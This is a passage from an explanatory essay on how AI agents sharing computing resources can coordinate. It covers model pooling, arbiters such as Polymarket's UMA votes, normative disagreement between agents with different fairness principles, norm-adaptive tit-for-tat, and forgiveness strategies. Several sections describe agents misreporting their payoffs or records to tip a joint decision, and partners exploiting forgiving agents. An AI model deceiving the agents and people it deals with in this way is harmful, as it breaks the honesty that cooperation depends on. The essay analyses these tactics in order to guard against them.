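Suppose A estimates from its records that a ten-minute rule would raise the companies' joint earnings by 2 a week compared with a thirty-minute rule, while B estimates from its own records that it would lower them by 1. The average is a gain of 0.5, so they adopt the ten-minute rule. But B's jobs often pause for twenty minutes, so B would rather keep the thirty-minute rule. If B reports a loss of 3 instead of 1, the average becomes a loss of 0.5 and the thirty-minute rule stays.

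Clifton proposes that agents refuse to combine models that differ too much. If A refuses whenever the reports are more than 4 apart, it will reject B's exaggerated report, which is 5 away from its own. Smaller lies still get through. If A had reported a gain of 1.5, B could have tipped the average by reporting a loss of 2. The limit also blocks honest agents from combining models when their records happen to differ widely, such as a gain of 2.5 and a loss of 2. They go back to their separate models, and probably to different rules. Clifton accepts this drawback and notes that agents in the simple version of his scheme will sometimes fail to agree even in equilibrium. It would help if agents could check parts of each other's models.

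Clifton illustrates the idea with a game of Chicken, in which each of two agents would prefer the other to yield. Each sees a slightly inaccurate version of the payoffs, and if they don't communicate, both refuse to yield a quarter of the time. In his simulation, agents could distort their reports by at most σ, a measure of the inaccuracy, and refused to cooperate only if the reports differed by at least 8σ. If σ is the standard deviation of the errors, agents would almost never have refused, so the example provides little evidence of how well refusals deter lying. Clifton says he found the figure by "fiddling around" and that real training would optimise it.

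Two problems remain even if everyone is honest. First, a shared model can be wrong, and agreeing on it doesn't make it safer. Clifton gives the example of agents that underestimate how often a warning system falsely reports a nuclear launch, and therefore put their weapons on sensitive triggers. Second, the agents have to agree in advance on how to combine their models and how to choose an outcome from the combined model. Their developers would need to coordinate on training them this way, which is another version of the problem the method is meant to solve.

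### An arbiter whose reading is final

A group can also let a third party decide which version of a rule applies. In *What Is Law?* (2012), Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast describe a legal order as, at its core, a public institution that classifies conduct as wrongful or not. The institution doesn't need its own police, because ordinary members can punish an offender, for example by refusing to trade with them. This works only if enough members do it together. People have their own ideas about what is wrongful, so they need a shared classification to know when others will join in.

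Suppose B and C are considering whether to refuse machines to A after a disputed early booking. Each gains 2 if both refuse and loses 3 by refusing alone, so each again needs to be more than 60 per cent sure that the other will refuse. Neither will act if their private readings of the rule agree only half the time. But both can act on the arbiter's published verdict if each knows that the other follows it, even when one of them would have decided the case differently.

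If an arbiter is slow, or its rulings reach only some members, they are again unsure which version of a rule applies. Its rulings must also match members' own views often enough for them to find the rulings worth following. A final ruling can be wrong or favour whoever controls the arbiter.

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, show how this works when a lot of money is at stake. On Polymarket, somebody proposes the outcome of a market and puts up money as a guarantee. The outcome stands unless somebody objects within a set period. A disputed outcome can go to a vote of people who hold tokens in a system called UMA, and those with a larger stake have more votes. One market asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether this was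 a suit. More than $200 million was traded on the question, and the vote went to "No". Traders complained that a few large holders had too much power and that the decision was subjective, while UMA's co-founder denied any manipulation.

### Can language models predict the arbiter?

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, April 2026) tested whether language models could take over the arbiter's job. The study collected 558 disputed events from Polymarket, 259 of which had a final ruling. Five models with web search had to decide these 259 according to Polymarket's rules, using only information from before the ruling. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted.

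In a second test, four of the models had to predict whether anyone would dispute a market, using only its rules and dates. They received twelve examples, then judged 549 disputed and 549 undisputed markets, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Agreed with the final ruling | Fully stable over three runs | Correctly forecast whether there would be a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% | 54.1% |
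| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% | 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% | (not tested) |

Wen and colleagues conclude that the wording of a rule gives only weak clues about future disputes, which they think arise mainly from changing facts, conflicting reports and late confirmation. Their claim about wording seems slightly too strong. GPT-4o's forecasts were right for only 40 per cent of 1,098 markets, which is too far below half to be bad luck, and always betting against them would have been right 60 per cent of the time. The texts evidently contained some information that the model interpreted backwards. Still, none of the models could reliably identify in advance which rules people would dispute, and the experiment did not test the authors' explanation for the disputes. A group that tries to remove every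 ambiguity from its rules before using them should expect to miss many.

The agreement of almost 90 per cent may overstate how well the models judged the disputes. The researchers told the models to ignore later information, but a model that found a report of the ruling could have copied it. They also don't report how often a fixed answer such as "No" would have matched the rulings. If most disputed markets resolved to "No", a model could score well without weighing any evidence.

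Even genuine agreement with the final ruling doesn't show that a model is correct, because the study treats that ruling as the right answer and it may be wrong. Suppose 90 per cent of rulings on yes-or-no questions are correct, and a model agrees with 90 per cent of all rulings. The model is always right if it disagrees only with the wrong rulings, but right 80 per cent of the time if it disagrees only with correct ones. A model that agreed with every ruling would copy all of the arbiter's mistakes and be right 90 per cent of the time. Stability over three runs doesn't distinguish these cases, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

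Agents can still coordinate by predicting the arbiter's rulings, even when those rulings are wrong. If A and B both know how it would rule on an early booking, they can settle the matter without asking. Correctness matters more for some questions than for others. The arbiter can be wrong about whether a job had been paused for ten minutes, because that is a question of fact. But there may be no right answer about whether "idle" should count from the pause or from the last write to disk until somebody decides, and then the agents mainly need to hear the same decision.

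## When agents cooperate by different standards of fairness

Two agents can hold the same version of a rule, read it in the same way and agree on every fact, and still fail to cooperate because they disagree about what is fair. This isn't a problem while ten minutes and thirty are equally good for both of them. But suppose A runs many short jobs and gains a lot from quick access to idle machines, while B's jobs often pause for twenty minutes and suffer when another agent takes over. Each round then pays as follows, with A's payoff first. (The option of working alone comes in later.)

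| | B applies ten minutes | B applies thirty minutes |
|---|---|---|
| **A applies ten minutes** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A applies thirty minutes** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The payoffs come from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), which adapts the classic game Bach or Stravinsky. In that game, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Both equilibria in the table are *Pareto-optimal*, meaning no other outcome would make one agent better off without making the other worse off. When a game has several such equilibria and the agents disagree about which is best, Stastny and colleagues call it a *bargaining problem*.

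### What different principles recommend

A *welfare function* is a formula that ranks outcomes for a group. The next table applies three of them to the two rules and to a compromise in which a coin toss, visible to both agents, picks the rule for each round.

| | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total | Lower payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten minutes** | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| **Thirty minutes** | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
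| **Coin toss** | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

The utilitarian function maximizes the total, so it selects ten minutes. The egalitarian function maximizes the worse-off agent's result, so it selects thirty. The Nash function maximizes the product of the two agents' results, so it selects the coin toss. If the agents use ten minutes in a share *p* of the rounds, the product is (2 + 2*p*)(2 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half.

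Strictly, the Nash function multiplies the agents' gains over having no agreement. If each could earn 1 by working alone, maximizing the function would mean choosing ten minutes in only a quarter of the rounds. Two agents that accept the Nash function can therefore still disagree if they expect different outcomes without an agreement.

Some outcomes are easier to rule out. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game with equilibrium payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). A welfare function is *impartial* if it doesn't matter which agent gets which payoff, so an impartial function ranks (1, 11) and (11, 1) equally. Both agents do better under (15, 10) than under (11, 1), so any impartial function that ranks outcomes higher when they are better for everyone must rank (15, 10) above (1, 11). An agent that insists on (1, 11) can't justify its demand with any such function. The same argument doesn't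 settle the scheduling game, because neither (4, 1) nor (1, 4) is better for both agents than (2, 2).

Impartiality is also enough when the game is symmetric. In the ordinary version of Bach or Stravinsky, the equilibria have payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3). Choosing between them with a fair coin gives each player 2.5 on average, which is acceptable under any impartial principle. Disagreement about fairness becomes a serious obstacle only in *asymmetric* bargaining problems, where swapping the agents' payoffs can produce a pair that isn't possible in the game.

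Another problem with the utilitarian and egalitarian functions is that their recommendations can depend on the units of the payoffs, because both functions compare one agent's payoffs with the other's. Suppose B's company reports its payoffs in a smaller unit, so that all its figures are four times as large. The ten-minute rule then gives payoffs of (4, 4) and the thirty-minute rule gives (2, 8). The utilitarian function now recommends thirty minutes and the egalitarian function recommends ten, although only the unit has changed. The Nash recommendation stays the same.

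### How two fair-minded agents earn nothing

Suppose one company trains agent A to maximise total earnings, and another trains agent B to help whichever agent is worse off. A waits ten minutes, B waits thirty, and both earn 0. The companies trained their agents separately and on incompatible welfare functions, a problem Stastny and colleagues call *normative disagreement*.

Making the agents less selfish would not help, even though each now follows the principle that suits it. If the companies had chosen the other way round, an egalitarian A would wait thirty minutes for B's sake, a utilitarian B would wait ten because A would gain so much, and both would again earn 0.

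### When fairness looks like defection

Stastny and colleagues define a norm as a package with three parts for each agent:

- the policies that comply with the norm;
- a test that looks at the history so far and returns true if somebody has deviated;
- a punishment policy, which the agent follows once the test returns true.

For example, a norm could require both scheduling agents to wait ten minutes and to respond to any deviation by continuing to wait ten minutes. This punishes deviation, since an agent that switches to thirty minutes alone earns 0 until it switches back. Another norm could require the same with thirty minutes. If the two agents follow different norms, each complies with its own norm and deviates from the other's.

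Stastny and colleagues tested this with *approximate Markov tit-for-tat*, an algorithm that Lerer and Peysakhovich developed in 2017. The original version learns a pair of policies that maximises the total payoff, along with a separate punishment policy. The agent cooperates until it detects that its partner is defecting, then punishes for a while. Stastny and colleagues let the designer replace the total payoff with any other welfare function. Their agent detects defection by comparing the rewards from its partner's actual action with those from the action that its own cooperative policy would have prescribed.

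In the scheduling game, this test doesn't identify the partner as a defector, because nobody gains from a mismatch. Each agent keeps following its own principle, and both keep earning 0 because neither has a way to respond to a disagreement.

The opposite mistake occurs in a game that Stastny and colleagues call the asymmetric bargaining Coin Game. Two agents move around a grid on which two coins appear at a time. They can take a "Cooperation" coin only by stepping on it together, while only the agent of the same colour can take a "Disagreement" coin. The total reward is highest if they always take the Cooperation coin, but one agent benefits more from this. Under a principle that also counts equality, the other agent would therefore sometimes take its Disagreement coin. If it does so and its partner is utilitarian, the partner sees a reward that its own plan didn't allow, classifies the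 action as defection and punishes it by waiting, so that neither agent collects anything.

### Results in four games

Stastny and colleagues trained agents in two games with a single obvious way to cooperate and in two asymmetric bargaining problems. In the original Coin Game, an agent earns 1 point for taking any coin and loses 2 points when the other agent takes a coin of the first agent's colour. The table shows the results of cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs played each other.

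| Game | Can an agent gain by defecting? | Several fair outcomes? | Result in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repeated prisoner's dilemma** | Yes | No | Agents usually cooperated |
| **Coin Game** | Yes | No | Agents usually cooperated |
| **Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky** | No | Yes | Slightly worse with the same welfare function, much worse with different ones |
| **Asymmetric bargaining Coin Game** | Yes | Yes | Slightly worse with the same welfare function, generally much worse with different ones |

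The comparison needed a measure of success that did not favour one principle. For each pair, the researchers calculated how close it came to the best possible result under each welfare function in the experiment, then kept the higher score. In the scheduling game, a pair that follows the thirty-minute rule gets 4/5 by the utilitarian function and 2/2 by the egalitarian one, so its score is 1. A pair that never matches gets 0 under both. (The experiments did not use the egalitarian function itself. They used one that subtracts a penalty for inequality from the total.)

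A second algorithm, LOLA, takes into account how an agent's behaviour changes what its partner learns. Although LOLA has no explicit welfare function, separate runs settled on different equilibria in Bach or Stravinsky, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate with each other. A company could therefore build an agent with a particular idea of fairness without choosing it.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. LOLA produced mostly egalitarian agents in the asymmetric Coin Game, so the researchers labelled runs "utilitarian" if they were slightly closer to the utilitarian outcome. Agents with different labels did only slightly worse together than agents with the same label. With tit-for-tat, some agents trained on the utilitarian function in Bach or Stravinsky learned the egalitarian outcome instead, and the researchers discarded them. Discarding them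 makes sense in a test of what happens when principles differ, but their training also shows that an agent may not follow the principle its designers gave it.

### Checking for a different principle before punishing

The remedy that Stastny and colleagues propose is a *norm-adaptive* policy, which can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far. Their version of tit-for-tat works like this:

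1. The designers give the agent a set of welfare functions that they consider acceptable. The agent starts with one of them, either at random or in order of preference.
2. It follows the policy that this function recommends and watches its partner.
3. If the partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent doesn't punish. It draws again at random from its own set.
4. If the partner's behaviour is defection rather than a different idea of fairness, the agent punishes as before.

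The order of the last two steps matters because an agent that tested for defection first would punish some partners for following a different standard of fairness.

Suppose A accepts both the utilitarian and the egalitarian function, while B accepts only the egalitarian one. A draws the utilitarian function and waits ten minutes. B waits thirty, and both earn 0. A recognises B's principle, draws again and gets the egalitarian function. From then on, both wait thirty minutes and earn 2. If A gives both functions equal probability from the start, it needs two draws on average, so the agents lose one round.

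Random draws also help when both agents are flexible. If each switched to the other's principle after a mismatch, they would trade places and fail again. But drawing at random takes longer to produce a match as the agents' sets of principles grow. If each agent accepts three principles, only one of which they share, and every principle requires something different, they will match on one draw in nine and lose eight rounds on average before they do. Stastny and colleagues therefore suggest that agents with many principles should more often try the ones their partner is likely to hold.

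In the repeated matrix game, the two agents failed to coordinate only when their sets of welfare functions did not overlap. The results for the asymmetric Coin Game are less clear-cut. The table shows the scores, where 1 is the best possible.

| First player accepts | Second player: utilitarian only | Second player: inequality-averse only | Second player: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
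| **Inequality-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A rigid utilitarian first player and a rigid inequality-averse second player scored only 0.12 together. Making the second player flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the first player flexible raised it to 0.91. But when the principles were swapped, two rigid agents scored 0.92 even though they still had no principle in common.

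The two players' different positions probably explain this. If the inequality-averse agent is the one that benefits more from the Cooperation coin, it is willing to let its partner take extra coins, and a utilitarian partner doesn't ask for any, so neither does anything the other would punish. In the scheduling game, two agents that each try to favour the other still collide, because they have to choose the same waiting time. The damage from a disagreement therefore depends on whether the agents' principles require incompatible actions in that game.

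### Why the rigid agent gets its way

A flexible agent is easier to cooperate with, but it ends up cooperating on its partner's terms. In the example, A accepted two principles and B only one, so they used B's. A earns 2 per round, which is more than the 0 it would get by holding out but half of what it would earn under a ten-minute rule.

Each company therefore has to decide how flexible its agent should be. Suppose A's company chooses between a rigid utilitarian agent and one that accepts both principles, while B's company chooses between a rigid egalitarian agent and a flexible one. When both agents are flexible, they settle on either rule with equal probability. Ignoring the rounds they lose while searching, the average payoffs are:

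| | B is flexible | B is rigid |
|---|---|---|
| **A is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **A is rigid** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A and B each do better by being rigid if the other is flexible, but if both are rigid, neither earns anything. This is another game of Chicken, so the companies face a new bargaining problem over whose agent should give way. In one equilibrium, each company installs a rigid agent with probability one third, so one pairing in nine earns nothing.

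Stastny and colleagues write that neither side is worse off when an agent that accepts only one fairness principle is replaced by a flexible agent that accepts that principle and others. This is true when the partner is rigid and the two would otherwise clash, but it doesn't seem true when the partner is flexible, because A's average then falls from 4 to 3.

They also derive a limit on how well agents can do without becoming exploitable. Suppose the utilitarian pair of policies and the egalitarian pair are both equilibria. A earns 2 when both agents follow the egalitarian policies. If A could earn more by playing its utilitarian policy against an egalitarian B, it would switch, and the egalitarian pair wouldn't be an equilibrium. So A can get at most 2 from this mismatch, and by the same reasoning B can get at most 1. An agent that does better than this against partners with different principles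 must be using a policy that isn't part of an equilibrium, so some partner could take advantage of it. The limit holds even if the agents can talk to each other.

The agents may not even reach (2, 1). If each punishes the first deviation forever, A will always wait ten minutes and B thirty, and both will earn 0.

### Can an agent be flexible without being exploited?

An agent could respond by staying flexible but favouring its own principle in the random draws. The next table shows how this would affect the scheduling game if both agents accepted both principles and kept drawing until their draws matched.

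| A's chance of drawing "utilitarian" | B's chance of drawing "egalitarian" | Average rounds lost | Chance of ending with ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 1 | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 4.6 | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 49.5 | 50% |

A gains a lot by favouring its own principle if B doesn't favour its own. Once B does the same, their chances are even again, but they lose more rounds before they agree. Agents that will interact for a long time might accept that loss, which gives each a reason to favour its own principle more strongly.

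The agents could also adopt a *higher-order norm*, a rule for choosing between principles, which might be to toss a coin once or to take turns. Stastny and colleagues allow for such norms in their definitions and suggest training agents to discuss which principles to use. But the agents may disagree about the higher-order norm too. A utilitarian has a reason to reject the coin toss because it lowers the total from 5 to 4.5, as does an egalitarian because B gets 1.5 instead of 2. A higher-order norm is most likely to work if the companies agree on it before they know which side it will favour.

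In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that an agent accept less than it considers fair only if its partner also ends up with less than the agent considers fair. In his example, two agents would each earn 8 without cooperation. One thinks (12, 12) is fair, and the other thinks (11, 13) is. If the first agent accepted (11, 13), it would reward partners for self-serving ideas of fairness. But it can accept (10, 11), because its partner then gets less than the 12 it would have received by agreeing to (12, 12).

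In the scheduling game, A considers (4, 1) fair and B considers (2, 2) fair. Under Yudkowsky's rule, they would have to settle for something below (2, 1). A reader of his post suggested dropping the extra loss and giving each agent exactly what the other considers fair for it, which is (2, 1), the same limit that Stastny and colleagues derived. The agents could reach it by using ten minutes in a third of the rounds, thirty minutes in another third, and not sharing in the rest. They would waste that last third, but they would still earn far more than two rigid agents do.

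Other readers objected that the version without the extra loss is fragile, because B's payoff would depend only on what A considers fair, so B could reduce A's share without losing anything itself. Yudkowsky's extra loss discourages this, but if both agents are honest, it also leaves both worse off than they need to be. His rule still needs each agent to have a definition of fairness, which he explicitly leaves open. The rule must also account for a partner's alternatives, because a less generous offer doesn't deter a partner who can make up the difference by dealing with someone else.

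It may also be possible to limit the damage when agents fail to agree. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) study a method for agents that may face threats. It gives the agent an additional goal, such as preventing the other side from burning its own money. If the agent cares about this exactly as much as about harm to its owner, the other side can threaten to burn money instead of threatening the owner. Carrying out that threat doesn't harm the owner, though the method doesn't help agents agree on what is fair. The researchers tried four ways of making language-model agents respond equally to both kinds of threat, and found that fine-tuning and extra software around the model worked better than simple prompting.

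### What if agents don't know each other's payoffs?

Norm-adaptive tit-for-tat requires agent A to know its partner B's rewards during both training and use. Without them, A can't work out what an egalitarian would do in B's position, so it can't tell whether B is an egalitarian or a defector. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that real companies may use different simulators and have reasons to hide their preferences.

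An agent that cares about its partner's payoff often has to rely on the partner to report it, so the partner can exploit the agent's principles by lying. B could claim that the thirty-minute rule earns it 4 instead of 2. A utilitarian A would then compare a total of 6 with a total of 5 and switch to thirty minutes. A could likewise mislead an egalitarian B by claiming that the thirty-minute rule earns A only 0.5. If B is choosing between the two rules, it would then prefer ten minutes, where the worse-off agent gets 1.

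### Tests on language models

Most tests of language models in this type of game use symmetric payoffs. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), matching on one option pays the two players 10 and 7, and matching on the other pays them 7 and 10. Players can take turns, as people often do. According to *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 did not take turns and performed poorly even with a partner that alternated. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that GPT-4 could predict the alternation when asked but didn't act on its prediction. Among later models tested in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to perfect coordination by the last round, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. These failures are little evidence of how models handle disagreements over fairness, because taking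 turns in a symmetric game satisfies every impartial principle.

Language models often seem to default to equal treatment when their needs differ. The agents in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) negotiated over shared resources for projects with different requirements. Both agents asked for identical amounts in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and almost half of those rounds ended with a worse result than they could have reached. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents continued to act symmetrically when one valued the outcome slightly more than the other, but switched abruptly to selfish play when the difference was large. A shared preference for equal treatment may therefore help two models coordinate when the situation is mildly unequal, but not when it is very unequal.

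Some models also punish even small departures from equality. In *Outraged AI* (2025), people punished more as a division became more unfair. The four language models tested punished at a high rate as soon as the split changed from 15:15 to 16:14, and overall they punished more often than people did. An agent like that would probably treat a utilitarian partner as an offender.

Other results suggest that models can be too accommodating. The language models in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) negotiated conservatively and accepted most offers, which a rigid partner could exploit. But a model's willingness to cooperate does not reliably predict how much it will concede. Affonso tested 25 models in 38 games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). The models' cooperation rates in the prisoner's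 dilemma ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent, yet the most cooperative models did not demand less when bargaining. A company that tests its agent only for defection could miss how it will behave when several cooperative outcomes are available.

Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, come closest to testing normative disagreement directly. Two agents debated for three rounds over how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicine and other resources among eight patients. One agent received documents on an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or egalitarianism. The other had no assigned framework or favoured certain demographic groups. The researchers chose a problem in which no single allocation was best under every framework, as in the scheduling game. The debate sometimes led to an allocation that met fairness criteria neither agent would have met alone.

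However, only one agent had an assigned ethical framework, and each submitted its own final allocation. The agents did not lose everything if their allocations failed to match, so the experiment can't show whether they would avoid the (0, 0) outcome. They ran on older open-weight models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, and did not consistently follow an assigned framework. A norm-adaptive partner would have trouble with such an agent because it has to recognise the agent's principle from its actions, and may mistake lapses for defection.

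## When a dispute should end cooperation

When A takes a machine from B at minute twelve, B usually has to respond before it can find out why. It can ask A for an explanation, forgive A and carry on, punish A for a limited time, or leave and take its outside option. The best response depends on the cause of the breach. In the table, A acts in bad faith if it knows which rule B follows and breaks it for its own gain.

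| B's response | A had an accident | A follows a different rule | A acted in bad faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask** | A reports the fault | The agents find the mismatch and can choose one rule | A can lie |
| **Forgive** | Sharing resumes at once | The same clash happens again | A has reason to repeat the breach |
| **Punish for a time** | Both lose several rounds for nothing | A sees an unprovoked breach and may strike back | A loses what it gained |
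| **Leave** | B loses a good partner | B loses a partner it could have agreed with | B stops losing jobs |

B should normally start by asking A about the clash, just as norm-adaptive agents check for a different idea of fairness before they punish. Asking takes little effort and helps whether the cause was an accident or a difference in rules. If the agents can't agree on the answer, an arbiter may be able to settle it. But B can't rely on the answer alone, because a dishonest partner can claim to have had an accident. A's later behaviour is better evidence, since an accident seldom happens twice in a row, while a difference in rules keeps causing clashes. If the clashes continue after B has stated its waiting time and A has accepted it, bad faith becomes much more likely.

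### Whether to stay for another round

Suppose B is deciding whether to keep sharing with A. As before, B earns 3 in a round when their waiting times match, 0 when they don't, and 1 when it works alone. B has a *discount factor* of 0.9, so a payoff counts for 10 per cent less with each round of delay. Earning *x* every round forever is then worth *x* / (1 − 0.9), or 10*x*, so working alone forever is worth 10 and matching forever is worth 30.

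Let *p* be the probability that A will match B from now on. If B has to commit permanently, staying is worth 30*p*, so staying is better when *p* is above one third, the same threshold as for a single round.

B needs much less confidence if it can try one more round and then leave. If the trial fails, B earns nothing in that round and 1 per round afterwards, which is worth 9 in total. It should stay if

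30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) ≥ 10,

so *p* has to be at least 1/21, or about 5 per cent. A failed trial lowers the value of B's future by 1, from 10 to 9, while a successful one raises it by 20. The other cases in the table follow from the same comparison.

| B's situation | Loss if A doesn't match | Gain if A does | Lowest *p* at which B should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| It must commit for good | 10 | 20 | 1/3 (33%) |
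| One round settles the matter | 1 | 20 | 1/21 (5%) |
| Five rounds settle the matter | 4.1 | 20 | 0.17 (17%) |
| One round settles it, but failure costs 2 more | 3 | 20 | 3/23 (13%) |

The third case could arise if B's only way to learn whether its jobs survived is a report every five rounds. The extra cost in the last case could be a penalty that a customer charges for a late job.

These thresholds assume that the trial gives a clear answer, that agreement lasts once it begins, and that B can still earn 1 per round if it leaves later. If B could earn only 0.5 per round by leaving after the trial, the threshold for a single trial would rise from 5 to 22 per cent. The calculation also assumes that agents who agree earn 3 from the start of the trial. If they instead earn nothing for five rounds while they sort out their rules, B needs a probability of agreement of about 35 per cent. A long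 negotiation can therefore be worse for B than leaving, even if it has a fair chance of success.

A partner can exploit B's willingness to try again. In the simple matching game, A gains nothing from a failed round, but in other settings A may be holding out for a rule it prefers, or may benefit when B's jobs fail. After each failure, B weighs the same loss of 1 against the same gain of 20. If every new excuse raises B's estimate of the chance of that gain back above 5 per cent, B will stay forever and earn nothing.

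B can protect itself by updating its confidence in A after each trial. Suppose B is initially 20 per cent confident that A is honest, and that an honest A would match in a given trial 80 per cent of the time, while a dishonest one never would. The first trial then has a 16 per cent chance of success, which makes it worthwhile. If it fails, B's confidence in A's honesty drops to 4.8 per cent and the chance that another trial succeeds is only 3.8 per cent, so B should leave whatever excuse A gives next.

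A more careful partner would comply just often enough to keep B from leaving. If A follows the rule in 40 per cent of rounds, B earns 1.2 on average, which is more than it would earn working alone. The threat to leave guarantees B only what it could earn elsewhere. To get more, B has to make breaches unprofitable for a partner it wants to keep.

### How long to punish

Game theorists usually study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each of two agents either keeps to an agreement (cooperates) or breaks it (defects). Suppose each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Defecting always earns more in the current round, so cooperation depends on how an agent's choice affects later rounds.

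The harshest response is the *grim trigger*, which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects forever. An agent facing it can earn 3 per round by cooperating, or 5 once and 1 per round from then on. With a discount factor δ, cooperation is at least as good if

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least one half. At 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. The grim trigger therefore deters cheating very well, but it also never recovers from a mistake. If each agent's move goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, cooperation will end after about 50 rounds on average, and it will not come back.

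*Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It became famous through computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod organised from 1980. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) notes that these tournaments produced no clear overall winner, although some types of strategy generally did better.

Tit-for-tat punishes a defection only once, but two tit-for-tat players also have trouble with mistakes. Suppose A defects by accident. In the next round, B defects and A cooperates, because each copies the other's last move. They then take turns defecting until another mistake, which is equally likely to make both cooperate or both defect. If both defect, they keep doing so until a further mistake makes them alternate again.

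Each of these patterns lasts about 50 rounds at an error rate of 1 per cent, and every second pattern is alternation. So in the long run, the players alternate half the time, both cooperate a quarter of the time and both defect a quarter. They cooperate on only half of their moves and average 2.25 points instead of 3. Rarer errors delay the first breakdown but don't change these shares. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the problem a "death spiral" of mutual defection, although a single error leads only to alternation.

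*Generous tit-for-tat* solves most of this problem by forgiving a defection with probability *q*. An agent that defects once earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the agent then cooperates, its partner retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, in which case the agent earns 0 instead of 3. A single defection is therefore unprofitable as long as 3(1 − *q*) is at least 2, so the highest safe forgiveness rate is one third. This assumes that both rounds count equally. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit drops to about 26 per cent.

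The table shows what different rates do if 1 per cent of moves go wrong. The last column leaves out errors.

| Forgiveness rate | Retaliations after one mistake, on average | Long-run cooperation | Payoff of a partner that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0 (tit-for-tat)** | They continue until another mistake | 50% | 1.0 |
| **10%** | 9 | 92% | 1.4 |
| **One third** | 2 | 97% | 2.3 |

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* and Affonso both use the 10 per cent version in their tests. Forgiving even at a low rate brings most of the improvement, and a persistent cheat gains less at the lower rate. But random forgiveness doesn't resolve a conflict between two rules. If A waits ten minutes and B waits thirty, they can start retaliating again over the next idle machine.

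### What people do when a breach may be an accident

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), tested how people deal with this uncertainty. They had 384 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with anonymous partners. Cooperating took 2 points from a player and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the group. Each game had a 7/8 probability of continuing after each round. In the main groups, the computer reversed each player's choice with a probability of 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own choice, but not when it had reversed their partner's.

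When cooperation gave the partner only 3 points, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and participants cooperated 32 per cent of the time. They cooperated 49 to 61 per cent of the time when the benefit was higher. The next table shows how errors affected the groups with a benefit of 8 points.

| Chance that a choice is reversed | Cooperation overall | Cooperated after a partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after defecting in response |
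|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| **1 in 16** | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| **1 in 8** | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People were more tolerant when a defection could have been an accident, and many later said they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt. They were also somewhat more tolerant at the lower error rate than at the higher one, a result that Fudenberg and colleagues call surprising and leave unexplained.

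The researchers also estimated which strategies participants used and calculated how well each strategy would do against that mix. These are some of the results for a benefit of 8 points and an error rate of 1 in 8.

| Strategy | Estimated share of players | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-two-tats** (defect after two defections in a row) | 20% | 29.7 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 7% | 29.0 |
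| **Grim trigger** | 4% | 24.0 |
| **Always defect** | 23% | 21.0 |

Always defecting was the most common strategy, but it did the worst of these four. People who always defect don't find out how others would have responded to cooperation, so they may never discover that they are losing points. Fudenberg and colleagues found that some of these players hardly ever tried cooperating.

Tit-for-two-tats did well partly because nobody took full advantage of it. A player who defects every second round never triggers its punishment. Someone who defected in the first round and then played tit-for-two-tats would have done slightly better than anyone who played it from the start, but no participant appears to have done this. An agent that learns from millions of games could easily find such a weakness.

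FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, which succeeded. But unlike B, the participants knew the error rate. B will excuse deliberate breaches if it overestimates how often A's clock fails, and punish accidents if it underestimates it.

### Punishment when nobody has cheated

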